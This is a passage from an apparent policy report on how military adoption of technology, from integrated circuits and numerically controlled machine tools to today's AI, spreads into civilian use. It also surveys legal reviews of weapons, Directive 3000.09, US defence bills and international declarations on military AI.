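|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government figures for the first three years are estimates. They also include NASA and other civilian agencies, so the military's own share was smaller. It is unclear how much smaller, because the Computer History Museum gives conflicting accounts of the largest buyer. One of its pages has Minuteman overtaking Apollo by 1965, while *ICs Rocket to Success* has Apollo leading through that year.

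These purchases helped civilian buyers mainly by bringing down the price. Many of the first circuits cost more than $100 each, but by November 1965 industrial customers could buy some types for a dollar, according to Electronics World (1965). Semiconductor companies cut costs as they gain experience. For one kind of memory chip in the 1970s, Slomovic reports that the price per bit fell to 68 per cent of its previous level each time total output doubled. After *n* doublings,

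price = starting price × 0.68<sup>*n*</sup>

so ten doublings reduce the price to about 2 per cent of where it started. Somebody has to buy the expensive early units before this can happen. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a paper on the American military and microcircuits, describes the armed forces as a "price-insensitive customer". They also gave manufacturers detailed reports on faults, and they wanted a second supplier for each product, which spread know-how from one company to another.

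Government purchases seem to have mattered more than research contracts. Slomovic quotes a 1977 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that practically none of the major semiconductor innovations had come directly from defence-sponsored projects. The table does not show how long civilian buyers would have waited without the government. Computer makers also had good reasons to want smaller and more reliable parts, so the purchases may have brought the civilian market forward by some years rather than created it.

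The military's influence did not last. The government bought 48 per cent of all American semiconductors in 1960 and 12 per cent in 1977. Chip companies lost interest in the military's special requirements, and in 1979 the Pentagon began funding a programme to catch up with the companies. It then restricted civilian use of the results because it feared the Soviet Union would copy them. Bell Labs had foreseen this kind of restriction in 1948, when it told the armed forces about the transistor only a week before the public because it worried they would classify it.

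Civilian companies bought integrated circuits because the circuits had become cheap and reliable, a benefit they could see without imitating the Air Force. The same kind of circuit could help a clerk do sums in a pocket calculator or do the clerk's job in a payroll computer.

### Requirements and standards: machine tools

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into parts. Traditionally, a skilled machinist guided it with cranks and levers, but under numerical control a coded program moves the tool. John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and MIT demonstrated the first numerically controlled machine tool in 1952.

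Hardly any manufacturers wanted numerically controlled machine tools before the Air Force created a market for them. Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, found that only one toolmaker had put its own money into the technology by 1953. In 1955 the Air Force changed the specifications for its stockpile of machine tools and committed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its suppliers' factories. It also paid the suppliers to learn how to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading numerical control. Toolmakers' research spending rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

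The Air Force also pushed for a single programming language, called APT, which could direct a tool along five axes at once. APT needed a large computer and highly trained programmers, and for years it was unreliable. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that worked, but their senior managers enforced APT because they wanted Air Force contracts. These contracts were "cost-plus", meaning the government covered the supplier's costs and added a profit, so the expense of APT hardly mattered to the aircraft companies, though it mattered a great deal to small workshops. Noble argues that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade and kept firms out of government work if they could not afford APT.

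Later research supports part of this account. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) explains that early numerical control stayed largely within the aircraft industry. The first computerised tools designed for wide commercial use came from Japan in the late 1960s, with support from its trade ministry. To save money, Japanese toolmakers left out the sensors that checked the position of the cutting edge. Their tools were not precise enough for aircraft but suited most other factories, and computerised tools spread widely from the 1970s.

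The American military therefore helped to pay for the invention of an automation technology and then steered it towards a product that few civilian firms could afford. Most factories waited about twenty years, until manufacturers in another country had redesigned it. The same could happen with AI if armed forces pay for systems that only they need.

### Noble's claim about managers' control

Noble's best-known claim concerns record-playback, an alternative to numerical control that General Electric and several smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947. The machine recorded the movements as a machinist made the first part by hand, then repeated them. According to Noble, this could be as accurate as numerical control, to a thousandth of an inch, without programmers or a computer. But the machinist still decided how to make the part and how fast.

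Noble argues that managers rejected record-playback largely for that reason. General Electric had just had the biggest strike in its history, led by machinists. One person who saw a demonstration asked for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". Noble also asked two managers at a Connecticut factory why the machine operators did not write their own programs. The managers first said the operators could not, then conceded that they could but that management did not want them to.

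Noble acknowledges other reasons for choosing numerical control. Some of the Air Force's parts were too complex for record-playback, numerical control promised bigger savings on special tooling, and the subsidies drew companies towards it. The interviews are good evidence that some managers wanted more control over the workforce, but they cannot show that managers would have chosen numerical control without the Air Force's money.

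In a December 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool software company, argued that small workshops had embraced numerical control and that it worked only under an experienced machinist. Kuttner said such workshops had about 90 per cent of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled equipment. The survey contradicts Kuttner's figure but supports the point that small workshops had adopted the technology. The larger plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so numerically controlled machines made up about the same share of the tools in large plants as in small ones.

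Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, followed 57 machining jobs and found that thirty years of numerical control had lowered average skill levels by 1 per cent or not at all. But an average can hide losses for particular workers. Boustan and colleagues studied seven metal industries, comparing industries that relied on types of tool that were computerised early with industries that did not. Total employment rose in the more exposed industries, but graduates gained jobs while less-educated workers lost them. Unionised employment grew and non-union employment shrank.

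These findings weaken the case for a link between spillover and gradual disempowerment. Factories let programs guide their tools but needed more people overall, partly to write the programs and repair the machines. AI may not repeat this pattern, since it can also write programs.

### People who change jobs

Roughly 200,000 people leave the American armed forces each year. Many of those leaving now have used the Pentagon's AI portal, and a logistics clerk used to letting software plan deliveries may expect the same from a civilian employer. The effect on office work is probably small, because the portal offers commercial models that civilian staff already use. It could be larger for skills that few civilian firms teach on the scale the armed forces do, such as supervising groups of drones.

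People also bring civilian habits into the armed forces. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it on new technology.

### Military use as proof of safety

A regulator who lacks evidence about a new technology may rely on the military's experience with it. In May 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, to create a faster approval process for reactor designs that the Defense or Energy Department had tested and shown to work safely. The commission is to review only the risks that arise from the new civilian use, not those the departments have already addressed.

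A similar rule for AI could let a hospital AI system skip much of its civilian review because an army had used it in field hospitals. The AI Act does not allow this, because a military system must meet the Act's requirements once it is used for civilian purposes. Officials could still cite military experience informally, in a procurement decision or a speech, which would be hard to trace.

### Defence research and private research

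Economists have measured one kind of spillover fairly well. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked whether government research money adds to companies' own research spending or replaces it. They used data on 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009, and a separate dataset on individual French companies.

A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may give money to industries that were about to expand their research anyway. The three economists dealt with this by using changes in defence research budgets. Their method works roughly as follows:

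1. They take the change in a country's total defence research spending, which depends largely on wars and politics.
2. They divide it among industries according to each industry's usual share.
3. They use this predicted amount, not the actual grants, to estimate how companies respond.

After the attacks of September 2001, American defence research spending rose sharply, and the aerospace industry received much of the money. Aerospace companies' research plans had not caused the increase, so a later rise in their private research spending is more likely to be a response to it.

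Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry rises by 10 per cent, privately funded research rises by about 5 to 6 per cent. If the government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $500 million, another $10 million from the government would lead companies to add $25–30 million. The economists also found that private research rose in the same industry abroad, and that the additional research raised productivity. The estimates would be misleading if the events that raise defence budgets also changed private research directly, for instance by creating expectations of large arms orders.

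More research does not always lead to more delegation. An aerospace company might use the money to design a lighter wing or a better display for pilots, without taking a decision away from anyone. It would also need to hire researchers. Even when research produces software that can replace staff, an employer still has to buy it, trust it and be legally free to use it. The study measured private research only within the industries that received the money, so it cannot show whether defence research leads a bank or a welfare office to automate.

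It also concerns research funding, whereas armed forces now buy much of their AI as existing products. A licence for a finished chatbot may add to a company's revenue without funding any particular research.

### Civilian companies now lead

In 1962 the US government bought every integrated circuit that American companies shipped. It has no comparable share of the AI market. Bowne's doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), points out that commercial industry pays for most AI development, and for civilian purposes. Bowne surveyed and interviewed people at AI firms and found that they regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its slow and unfamiliar contract rules. The Pentagon has since sped up its buying, but it still mostly adapts what civilian companies have made.

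The sums involved are small for the suppliers. In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI, and in July it signed others with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend, not what it has promised to spend. Even if it spent the full amount in one year, the money would be:

- less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at more than $20 billion a year at the end of 2025
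- less than 0.7 per cent of Anthropic's, which had passed a yearly rate of $30 billion by April 2026
- about 0.05 per cent of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet

Broader budgets show a similar pattern. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and related AI for fiscal year 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest more than $600 billion in 2026, mainly in data centres. The two figures are not fully comparable because much of the Pentagon's money is for drones, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

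In March 2026 the US Army signed an agreement with Anduril, which makes drones and military software, worth up to $20 billion over as long as ten years. Purchases on this scale could lower the cost of drones, sensors and the software that coordinates them, which might later benefit delivery or farming companies, but they do little to make AI systems cheaper for insurers.

Palantir is a more likely channel because it sells similar software to government and commercial customers. In 2025 it earned about $1.9 billion from the US government and $1.5 billion from American companies. Government work helped pay for products that it now sells to hospitals and factories, much as the Minuteman missile program helped pay for early integrated circuits.

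Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, also find that private experts drive most military innovation in AI. Governments want those experts to work freely because that produces better technology, but they also want to control what the experts build and who gets it. Johansen and Kruck expect governments to impose binding rules on companies when technology changes fast and rivalry between states is intense. Such rules could slow civilian automation by restricting what a company may sell or to whom.

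The Pentagon can put more pressure on a supplier than its spending alone would allow, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic. But that dispute was over limits on military use, and the Pentagon did not ask any civilian firm to automate.

### Has anyone automated because the military did?

There is little direct evidence, and the clearest comes from shipbuilding. In December 2025 the US Navy announced it would spend $448 million on Ship OS, a project to put Palantir's data and AI software into shipyards and about 100 suppliers, starting with those that build submarines. The Navy says the software cut one planning task from 160 hours of manual work to under ten minutes in a trial at the shipbuilder General Dynamics Electric Boat. The Navy is paying its suppliers to automate, as the Air Force did in 1955. Some of these suppliers may also make parts for civilian customers and use the software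 for that work, but the Navy's figures cover only submarines and do not show whether any planner lost a job.

Software suppliers face a milder requirement. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It encourages the Pentagon's own organisations to use AI in writing software but does not require suppliers to do so. A person must approve any AI-generated change to code that affects safety or security, and development teams must record which models they used. If suppliers apply the same procedures to their civilian products, the practice of human review will spread to civilian software.

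Evidence from regulated civilian industries is weaker still. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that JPMorgan Chase had used Palantir's software, developed for intelligence agencies, to watch its employees for signs of wrongdoing. But the software needed a large team to run it, and the bank had its own reasons to worry about fraud. Hospitals and insurers also have strong reasons to automate that are unrelated to defence, such as staff shortages and the cost of paperwork.

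To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar companies with and without defence contracts, before and after the armed forces adopted a particular AI tool. If the contractors then automated their civilian work sooner than the others, spillover would be a plausible explanation. The suppliers in the Navy's project would be a good place to start, because they are joining at different times and many similar metalworking firms are not taking part.

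## Weapons reviews and autonomy directives: limits that militaries set themselves

Armed forces that are exempt from civilian AI laws still limit their own use of AI, mainly in two ways. Government lawyers check whether troops could lawfully use each new weapon, and defence ministries write directives on how much a machine may do without a person.

### A weapons legal review from start to finish

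Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires states to review whether international law would forbid the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its Defense Department has required similar reviews since 1974.

Suppose an army wants to buy a small flying bomb that circles over an area and dives at artillery. The purchasing office sends the reviewers the design, the test results and a description of how troops will use it. In Britain and the United States the reviewers are mostly military lawyers, while Sweden uses a panel that also includes doctors and engineers. They ask four main questions:

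- Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon, as treaties ban poison gas and blinding lasers?
- Would it cause more suffering than its military purpose requires?
- Can troops direct it at a military target and limit its effects?
- Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment?

The reviewers can approve the weapon, refuse it, ask for changes or attach conditions. They might allow the flying bomb only in open country, where few civilian objects look like a gun. They judge the weapon's expected use, so even after they approve it, the commander still has to decide whether each strike is lawful.

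Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2015 that fewer than 20 states had a regular review procedure. That is still the usual estimate, but it is old and counts only states with publicly known procedures. The real number could be higher, because the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews or even disclose that they conduct them.

### Systems that learn and software that only advises

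The review procedure suits a rifle, which will work the same way next year as it did in the test. But a flying bomb's ability to distinguish a gun from a tractor depends on its training data, the landscape and the season, and developers keep replacing its software. Lawyers could not keep up with a full legal review of every update, but without any further reviews, troops would soon be using a weapon that nobody had reviewed in its current form. A workable compromise would be to approve a minimum level of performance, test each update against it, and repeat the legal review when an update falls short or the army sends the weapon somewhere new.

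U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, takes a similar approach. It would require the Defense Department to monitor AI-enabled weapons continuously and identify changes in their design or surroundings that call for new tests or another legal review.

Weapons reviews are harder to apply to decision aids. A program that ranks targets injures nobody by itself, so most of the reviewers' questions don't apply to it, and the bomb used on the target has already passed its own review. Some lawyers would treat such a program as a "means or method of warfare", but states have not agreed on this. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

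That proposal would bring the most consequential military AI under review, but it needs a limit on what it covers. An outdated database contributed to the strike on the Minab school, and few people would call a database a weapon. It might be sensible to extend review only as far as software that recommends a particular person or building for attack.

### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023.

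Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. The rule therefore does not require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version, told the news site Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

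Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That phrase usually means that a person approves each attack, which the directive does not require.

Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it.

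Several kinds of system need neither approval:

- weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, such as most homing missiles
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks by shooting at objects, such as the Phalanx gun
- supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles in the same way
- systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

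The directive does not apply to cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles. It also excludes software that is not part of a weapon, so an officer can use Maven to work through hundreds of targets without a review under 3000.09.

Whether a weapon is exempt therefore depends largely on what counts as a target that a person has selected. Schiff's bill, which borrows much of the directive's vocabulary, would let an operator select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank for the weapon to attack wherever it finds one. By that standard, a Ukrainian-style drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has picked would be exempt. The exemptions may help explain why a spokesperson could say in March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. When a reporter asked again in 2023, the department would not say, according to DefenseScoop's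 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews, but not the ordinary legal review of the weapon. The directive doesn't limit how long a waiver can last.

The 2023 revision mostly clarified the review process. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the reviews, but imposed no major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The criticism is fair if the aim is to keep people in each decision to attack. The directive is more useful for catching badly designed weapons before they reach the troops, because three senior officials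 have to sign off on the result.

### The revision ordered in 2026

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national-security AI, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews of the policy after that. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

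Faster revision does not necessarily mean looser rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", and that a clearer one could extend review to systems that now avoid it.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without releasing it.

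### What Congress has added

Congress has left the content of the directive to the Pentagon and concentrated on finding out how the department uses it. It has done so through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill it passes every year. Basumallik and colleagues trace three steps:

| Defence act for fiscal year | What the Pentagon must tell the defence committees | When |
|---|---|---|
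| 2024 | Any change to Directive 3000.09, and the reasons for it | Within 30 days |
| 2025 | Which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, including those with a waiver | Every year until the end of 2029 |
| 2026, section 1061 | Any waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The notice of a waiver must be unclassified, though the department may attach a classified annex. The committees could publish the main part, but they do not have to. They also cannot veto a waiver. Section 1061 does not require a second notice if the department extends a waiver past its expected end, and Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring one. Otherwise, a waiver for an urgent need could last for years, much like the emergency powers that officials renew themselves.

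The 2026 act also goes beyond weapons by creating a committee of senior officials to plan for very advanced AI, including safeguards to "maintain appropriate human decision-making". The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, but it has no staff or budget of its own, and at the end of June there was no public evidence that it existed. The committee and the act's standard assessment of AI models could eventually produce limits on delegation in offices and headquarters, but Congress left nearly all the content to the department.

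### The 2027 defence bill

The fiscal year 2027 bills would go further, the Senate's much further than the House's. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House committee's text would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. The new policy would have to preserve commanders' responsibility for the use of force and include a way to identify who authorises, supervises and stops each use.

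The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its text on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the text would put the existing reviews into law and spell out what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the department would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

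Those records would be valuable after a strike like the one on Minab, because investigators could see what the software had shown and when. They would be less useful if they covered weapons but not the targeting software that supplies the weapons with coordinates.

The Senate text would also forbid AI from making a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Gillibrand's own bill had proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the Senate text does not include one. A president could therefore make the final decision from a list of targets that software had drawn up.

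The committee's text urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies and largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons. That may explain why the Republican majority accepted language that follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes that bill's provision on "ultimate human responsibility."

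The text does not mention the waiver for urgent military need. If the reviews became law without the waiver, the deputy secretary might lose the power to skip them, because an official cannot normally waive a statute without permission from Congress. The department would probably argue that the waiver survives as part of the existing process. Setting a clear time limit on waivers would be better than leaving lawyers to settle whether they are still allowed.

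Schiff's separate bill is stricter about weapons that lose contact with their operators. It would forbid them to attack anything a person had not already selected. An army facing heavy jamming would object, since jamming is one of the main reasons to want autonomy. But the rule would still let a drone finish attacking a target its operator had chosen.

None of these provisions had become law by early December. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urged negotiators to include strong safeguards. On 4 December, the compromise text was expected within days, according to Faisal (2026)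 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It was not yet public whether the negotiators had kept the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

### Cuts to the testing office

The Senate's rules rely on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own purchases, and the director reports to both Congress and the defense secretary. Under the Senate text, the office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons behave as expected against an enemy who adapts.

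In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, saying much of its work was redundant. The department's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The services run their own tests, so some duplication is likely, but they also want their programmes to succeed. Independent testing is most useful for software whose failures are hard to predict. Lawyers reviewing a weapon also depend on test results, because they cannot tell from a neural network's code whether it will recognise an ambulance.

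### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's main policy, JSP 936, is a Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI published in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the ministry and the armed forces, from weapons to office software. Each part of the organisation must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The riskiest projects go to senior officials or ministers. In a 2022 policy, Britain also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as "appropriate levels of human judgment".

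NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. "Governability" includes being able to notice unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The principles help allies write compatible national policies, but NATO cannot punish a member that ignores them. None of the principles requires a person to make any particular decision.

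China's stated position sounds stricter but may restrict less. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human involvement from start to finish, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing a competent army would want, because commanders need to be able to stop their own weapons. China has no publicly known equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so it is unclear what its officers must do before they field an autonomous weapon.

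In November 2024, U.S. President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not agree on any way to verify that the other side was doing so.

### The American framework of October 2024

For a time, American rules on national-security AI also limited delegation outside weapons. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for defence and intelligence agencies that banned some uses. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum, or use it to track people solely because they had exercised rights such as free speech. They also had to keep a person involved in the steps that inform and carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, they had to assess the risks, test the system and train the people who oversaw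 it, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The rule on asylum was close to a true limit on delegation, because it reserved a decision for people no matter how well the software performed. It also applied to agencies that a military exemption usually covers.

NSPM-11 replaced the framework as the main policy in June 2026, about 20 months after the framework's release. It gave officials 90 days to write rules for AI in national-security systems. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), those rules should be as consistent as possible, "where appropriate", with the White House's guidance for civilian agencies. This requirement resembles the equivalent-conduct clause for warships and has the same weakness, because the exempt agencies will have a large say in what is appropriate. A classified annex covers the more sensitive matters.

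### Publicity, enforcement, reversal and reach

A limit that an organisation sets for itself is more credible if outsiders can see and enforce it and the organisation's leaders cannot easily drop it. For gradual disempowerment, it also matters whether the limit covers the work of analysts, clerks and planners as well as weapons.

| Limit | What the public can see | Who else can enforce it | How a government can drop it | Reach beyond weapons |
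|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons legal review | The duty, but rarely the results | Almost nobody; other states can protest | A party must give at least a year's notice to leave the protocol | Little, unless targeting software counts |
| Directive 3000.09 | The text, but few decisions | Nobody directly | The Pentagon can reissue it | None |
| US defence acts, 2024–2026 | The text; reports go to committees | Congress, through hearings and budgets | Congress must pass a new law | Assessment of AI models |
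| JSP 936 | The text | Parliament can question ministers | The ministry can rewrite it | All defence AI |
| NATO principles | The text | Nobody | Allies must agree | All defence AI |

Outside enforcement is the weakest part of each of these limits. Courts seldom review how an army chooses its weapons. Suppliers could use their contracts as a check, but NSPM-11 directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy. The treaty duty to review weapons is the hardest limit to drop, but it does not bind the United States, which reviews its weapons under its own rules.

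JSP 936 and the NATO principles apply most widely beyond weapons, but they mainly concern whether AI is reliable and whether someone is responsible for it. A ministry could replace most of its analysts with AI and still meet both conditions.

Self-imposed limits adapt faster than treaties, as their defenders argue. The wording of Article 36 has not changed since 1977, and states have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. A treaty written in 2014 might have covered armed drones in detail but omitted language models. Officers also know things that diplomats do not, such as how often radio links fail in battle.

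A government can loosen a limit just as quickly, as the 90-day order for Directive 3000.09 shows. Congress could avoid some of this by writing a few duties into law, such as keeping records and giving notice of waivers, while leaving technical standards to the Pentagon. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that more detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to reconsider them.

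Armed forces also have their own reasons to keep some limits. A weapon that attacks the wrong target may kill people on its own side, as American Patriot missiles did in Iraq in 2003, so commanders are likely to defend testing and an off switch even under pressure to move faster. As with the collision regulations at sea, they do not have the same self-interest in keeping people in jobs that software can do.

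## International talks on military AI: the Political Declaration, REAIM and the United Nations

A government can loosen the limits it sets for its own armed forces whenever it likes. A limit shared with rivals would be harder to drop, and armies would have less reason to want to drop it because they would be less afraid of falling behind. Since 2023 governments have discussed military AI at summits, at the UN and in direct talks between the United States and China, but they have not agreed on a legally binding limit.

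### The Political Declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final text that November. Governments that endorse it commit to ten measures, which come down to the following:

- use military AI in line with international law, with the help of steps such as legal reviews
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences
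- reduce unintended bias
- give each system a clearly defined use and test it rigorously for that use
- train staff to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily
- keep methods, data sources and documentation open to audit by their own defence personnel
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch a system off

By late November 2024, the United States and 57 other states had endorsed the Political Declaration. They included Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and every EU member, according to *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student report for the UN's disarmament research institute. China, Russia and India did not endorse it.

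The declaration is not legally binding, and under it only an army's own staff check that army's AI. But it covers a wide range of systems. The Defense Department explained in 2023 that military AI includes payroll, recruitment and intelligence systems as well as weapons.

There is no sign that the Trump administration has formally withdrawn from the declaration or tried to recruit more endorsers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that "too many" international efforts promoted "burdensome" regulations, as Grantland and colleagues note. But the United States could ignore the declaration and still meet most of its commitments, because American diplomats modelled it on rules the Pentagon already had, such as legal reviews and senior approval of autonomous weapons. The declaration may have had more effect in countries without such rules.

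### Three REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. Each summit has ended with a legally non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
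| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 later | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text mostly acknowledged risks and invited further discussion. The A Coruña text has 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), it also encourages governments to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". None of the three summits came closer to verification than this, and each government still decides what to withhold.

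Support fell less than the closing-day figures suggest, because some governments signed late. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, counted 40 endorsers three weeks after the summit, and *A Coruña Declaration*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45. Even 45 is only about half the number of states that attended (85).

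The Spanish list includes three nuclear-armed states (Britain, France and Pakistan) and Ukraine, which is at war. Five EU members that had endorsed the American declaration are missing: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Fear of Russia could explain most of these absences, but Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed.

In September 2025, the summits' own expert commission made five main recommendations. According to RSIS, the A Coruña text took up two of them, on legal and ethical principles and on national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It left out a permanent forum for dialogue, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS was not surprised by the last omission, since nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It is unclear whether there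 will be a fourth summit.

### Why support fell

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. RSIS mentions American threats to annex Greenland and the momentum lost when the summit was postponed from 2025. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves when their adversaries are moving fast.

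The American refusal fits the Action Plan's general opposition to international AI rules. China's is harder to explain, because its official position seems compatible with the text. Its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems must always remain under human control, according to the ministry statement in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He also called for the UN to play its due role.

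The same article relays an analysis by Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Jin wrote that China found principles such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the framework would lock in a Western lead. He added that China was catching up in military AI and wanted to keep room to develop and deploy it. This is not an official explanation, but the last reason is plausible because it is less flattering to China than the others. Jin's account of American motives, which include containing rivals, deserves more caution. He thought both countries also worried that a rival might break its promises without anyone being able to prove it.

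### Votes in the General Assembly

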